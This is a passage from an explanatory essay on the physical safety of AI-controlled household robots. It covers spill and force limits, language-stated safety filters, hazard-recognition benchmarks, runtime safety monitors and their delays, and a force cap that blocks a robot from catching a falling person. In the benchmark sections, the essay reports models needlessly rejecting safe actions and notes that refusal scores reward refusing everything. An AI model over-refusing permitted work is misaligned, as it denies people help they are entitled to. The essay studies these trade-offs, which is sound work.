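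For spills, the controller can calculate the tilt of the gripper from the joint angles without using a camera. The safe angle depends on the container. A cup 8 cm across that is filled to 1 cm below the rim spills when it tilts by more than

arctan(1/4) ≈ 14°

If the robot kept everything it held within 14 degrees of upright, it could carry the cup but not pour from it, and it couldn't turn a plate on its edge to put it in a rack.

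Liquid can also spill from an upright cup. When an arm brakes at 5 m/s², the liquid's surface can tilt by arctan(5/9.81), or about 27 degrees. A protective stop that prevents a collision could therefore throw hot coffee over the person it was meant to protect. If the arm stops while pouring from a kettle, the water keeps flowing.

A forbidden zone around the stove is the strongest of these limits. If the arm and the stove are both bolted down, the safety controller can enforce the zone from the joint positions alone, whatever the policy commands. A robot on wheels also needs a reliable estimate of its own position. In either case, the robot can't cook, and the zone doesn't cover a hot pan that someone has carried to the table.

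Locking the hazard away may work better than restricting the robot. A locked medicine cabinet, or a stove that only a person can switch on, protects people even if the robot doesn't recognize the danger. But it also prevents the robot from bringing people their medicine or making their dinner.

In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) try to make such limits more flexible by letting the user state them in words. They point out that harms such as spilling a drink, toppling a stack or putting something heavy on a fragile surface don't naturally translate into a fixed distance that a filter can check. Writing the rule into the policy's instructions isn't enough either, because current vision-language-action models may ignore safety instructions unlike those in their training data.

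The filter is a neural network trained to estimate how close the robot would come to breaking the stated rule if it took the proposed action and then acted as safely as it could. If the estimated margin is too small, the filter searches for a similar action that it rates as safe. In tests where the robot moved objects, wiped tables and stacked blocks, the filter reduced violations and partly carried over to rules that weren't used in training.

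This is useful, but unlike a speed cap, it depends on the network recognising the spill or the fragile surface, and no proof covers the network's mistakes. The version that works from camera images also relies on π0.5, a vision-language-action model, to represent the scene. If the robot's policy is also π0.5, the network and the policy could misread the same object.

### How well models recognise danger

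Sermanet and colleagues released the first of Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks in March 2025. To create dangerous scenes without endangering anyone, they used one AI model to suggest changes to ordinary robot camera images, such as adding a small child, and another to draw them. They also wrote scenarios based on hospital injury reports. The tested model had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable in the situation shown or described. Its answers matched people's judgements up to 84.3% of the time when it was also given a "constitution", a list of rules for safe behaviour generated from the same kinds of data.

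Jindal and colleagues followed this in September 2025 with ASIMOV-2.0, which has 319 text scenarios, 287 videos and 164 images paired with a rule. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic identified the most likely type of injury in 92.3% of the text scenarios on average. Top scores fell to 74% when the models had to judge how an action would affect the risk, and to 66% when they had to judge how severe the danger would be afterwards. The models were also worse at recognising risks in videos than in text. Accuracy fell by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and by 40% for GPT-5.

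The images come closest to testing the extended limits described above. The model receives a rule, such as a maximum weight or a ban on hot objects, and has to point to the items in the picture that it may handle. The tested models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They were given the rule, so their mistakes came from working out which objects it applied to. After further training on only 200 examples, one of Google DeepMind's robotics models had a lower violation rate than any of the others, which suggests that developers can improve this skill with fairly little data.

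Recognising one dangerous action is easier than planning a whole task safely. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested both with household scenes described in text, so the models didn't have to interpret images. In the first test, nine models judged 1,000 single actions, half of them safe. The best model was right 92.6% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro caught 99.2% of the unsafe actions but also rejected about 23% of the safe ones.

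In the second test, the models planned 243 household tasks, such as heating a slice of potato in a microwave that has a metal spoon inside. Each scene contained an average of 12 hazards and 96 objects. Gemini 3 Pro completed 78% of the tasks safely, and every other model scored below 65%. Small error rates compound over long tasks. A planner that avoided each of 12 unrelated hazards 98% of the time would avoid all of them in only 78% of its plans (0.98¹²). Some of the hazards are minor, such as leaving the fridge open, so these failure rates can't be read as injury rates.

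A separate monitor could watch the robot and stop it when something looks dangerous, but it has to act at the right time. Pu and colleagues tested this with 438 videos of household robots, made with a physics simulator and a video generator. They marked when each robot visibly began to move towards danger and when it was too late to intervene. The highest-scoring model, InternVL3.5-8B, reported a danger in 97% of the videos, but every video contained a hazard, so a monitor that always raised the alarm would have scored 100%. The model's warning came in the ideal period in only 22% of the videos, and in 54% it came before the robot had started to do anything dangerous.

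Pu and colleagues also built a faster monitor, which passes only uncertain cases to a large model. It still took 3.1 seconds on average to respond. In that time, the dish-stacking arm could travel 1.6 m at 0.51 m/s.

Newer models are quicker, but timing still matters. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's planning model for robots finds the key moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. If a kettle pours 50 ml per second, an error of that size could add 48 ml of hot water. The model can also halt a humanoid when a person comes near and let it resume once the area is clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible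 tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

### Tests of the policies themselves

Most tests so far concern models that describe, judge or plan actions. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained eight vision-language-action models on nearly 20,000 collision-free demonstrations, then tested them controlling a simulated arm. A run counted as a success only if the arm finished the task without breaking any safety rule. In a separate test, two models that reason about robot tasks received a picture and a hazardous instruction, which they had to refuse.

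The table gives results in per cent. The physical test results are for π0.5, the best of the eight models. In these tests, level 1 uses familiar conditions, and levels 2 and 3 add changes such as moving obstacles, unfamiliar objects or reworded instructions. In the refusal test, level 1 contains openly malicious instructions, level 2 physical hazards and level 3 hidden traps.

| Test | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
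|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping an object in a safe place | 79 | 59 | 35 |
| Interacting with a simulated person | 85 | 89 | 83 |
| Avoiding clutter on a table | 58 | 63 | 57 |
| Avoiding a hand that holds an object | 55 | 59 | 51 |
| Refusing dangerous instructions, RoboBrain 2.0 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Refusing dangerous instructions, RynnBrain | 56 | 72 | 36 |

Most of the failures in the physical tests weren't collisions. In the hardest test with a hand, π0.5 collided in 10% of runs but failed in 49%. Often the arm hesitated, got stuck or ran out of time. In other runs, it firmly grasped the wrong object without a collision because two objects looked alike. Picking up the wrong bowl does little harm, but the same mistake with a pill bottle could poison someone, and a collision monitor wouldn't detect it.

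The refusal scores look worse than those in the text tests, partly because the two models are small and the instructions are deliberately misleading. The score also doesn't penalize needless refusals, so a model that refused everything would get 100%. Many of the models in these benchmarks are older than the best ones in late 2026, which would probably score higher. But even a score of 99% would mean one mistake in every hundred dangerous situations.

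### Is the physical side already solved?

Some writers on AI-controlled robots divide safety into two problems. The first is controlling motion and force, for example to avoid collisions, and the second is choosing actions that are right in their context. They argue that existing methods handle the first problem well, but that almost nothing protects against bad decisions.

An energy barrier works the same way for a neural network as for any other controller, and it requires no information about the task. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) calls barrier functions a strong tool for physical feasibility, but notes that they can't determine whether an action is semantically acceptable. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* argues that developers will have to fix frequent failures before they can sell home robots. Robot models typically succeed at 80% to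 90% of their tasks in published tests, and customers won't accept a robot that fails that often, sometimes by hitting someone. The institute is more worried about models that pass their tests and then cause unexpected harm.

The judgement tests support the claim that decisions remain an open problem. The claim that the physics is well handled is much weaker, because the body-region limits are based on pain reports from healthy adults, the best data on sharp objects come from pigs and chickens, and no low cap on energy is workable for a standing adult-sized humanoid.

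Learned policies are not physically safe on their own. In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), the model GR00T N1.7 completed 94% of its simulated tasks but met the safety criteria in only 72% of runs, so at least 22% of its runs were both successful and unsafe. This doesn't prove that an external cap would fail, but it does mean that a policy's apparent competence doesn't justify leaving the cap out.

The commercial argument is also weak for rare but serious injuries. Customers would notice a robot that drops one plate in ten, but a robot that seriously injured someone in one household in 10,000 each year might still sell very well. The institute itself doubts that companies will fill the safety gap without outside pressure.

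The two problems are also harder to separate than the division suggests, because the safe energy depends heavily on the object's shape. To use anything above the lowest limit, an engineer needs a robot that can identify what it is holding, so choosing the physical limit becomes partly a matter of judgement.

In Or's example of a warehouse robot, separate checks on meaning and motion both miss the danger. A filter for dangerous instructions lets the robot drive to a pallet because the instruction is harmless. The motion controller also accepts the command because its map shows a clear path. At 1.2 m/s the robot needs 0.95 m to stop, including a safety margin, but a hidden obstacle has reduced the reliable clearance to 0.8 m. To catch this kind of danger, Or proposes also checking before every action whether the robot's information is good enough to act on.

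The physics is nearly as well handled as claimed for a light, fixed arm with a blunt gripper, but neither physical nor semantic safety is solved for a humanoid carrying a pan of hot oil. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a mixture of semantic, physical and operational safeguards, on the grounds that no single layer is a perfect barrier. This seems sensible as long as one recognition error can't disable several layers at once.

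### When a cap prevents a rescue

A strict cap can also cause harm by stopping a robot from helping. Suppose a 60 kg older person starts to fall, and a robot is close enough to catch them. If they topple stiffly, like the 1.8 m rod used earlier to model a humanoid, they go from leaning 5 degrees to leaning 30 degrees in about 0.9 seconds. Their chest is then moving at about 1.9 m/s.

A 4 kg arm would need about 7 J of kinetic energy to move with the chest and soften the catch, 14 times its 0.52 J cap. At its permitted speed of 0.51 m/s, it could move only about 45 cm before the person reached that angle.

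The force limit is an even bigger obstacle. By 30 degrees the person has 71 J of kinetic energy, and gravity adds about as much again while the robot brings them to rest over the next 30 cm. The average force needed is

(71 J + 73 J)/0.3 m ≈ 480 N

A robot limited to pushing with 140 N can't stop the fall. Pushing that hard at chest height, it couldn't even hold up a stiff person leaning more than about 20 degrees. A robot that goes limp on contact would give way as the person fell against it. Catching the person might bruise them or even crack a rib, but a broken hip from the fall could be much worse.

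An engineer could add a rescue mode that raises the limits when someone falls. But if the policy can switch this mode on, the cap depends on the policy's decisions. If a separate fall detector controls the mode, the cap is only as reliable as the detector. Someone who bends down quickly might set off the detector, and the robot would then lunge at them with the force needed to catch an adult.

A robot can give some help within the cap. An arm with its brakes on can serve as a handrail, because the brakes can resist a large load without the motors adding any energy. The robot can also call an ambulance after a fall.

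The dish-stacking arm loses little by keeping the cap, because its motors are probably too weak to catch an adult even without it. The choice is harder for a robot like NEO, which can lift 70 kg and might be strong enough to catch someone, because that strength also makes a mistaken rescue more dangerous.
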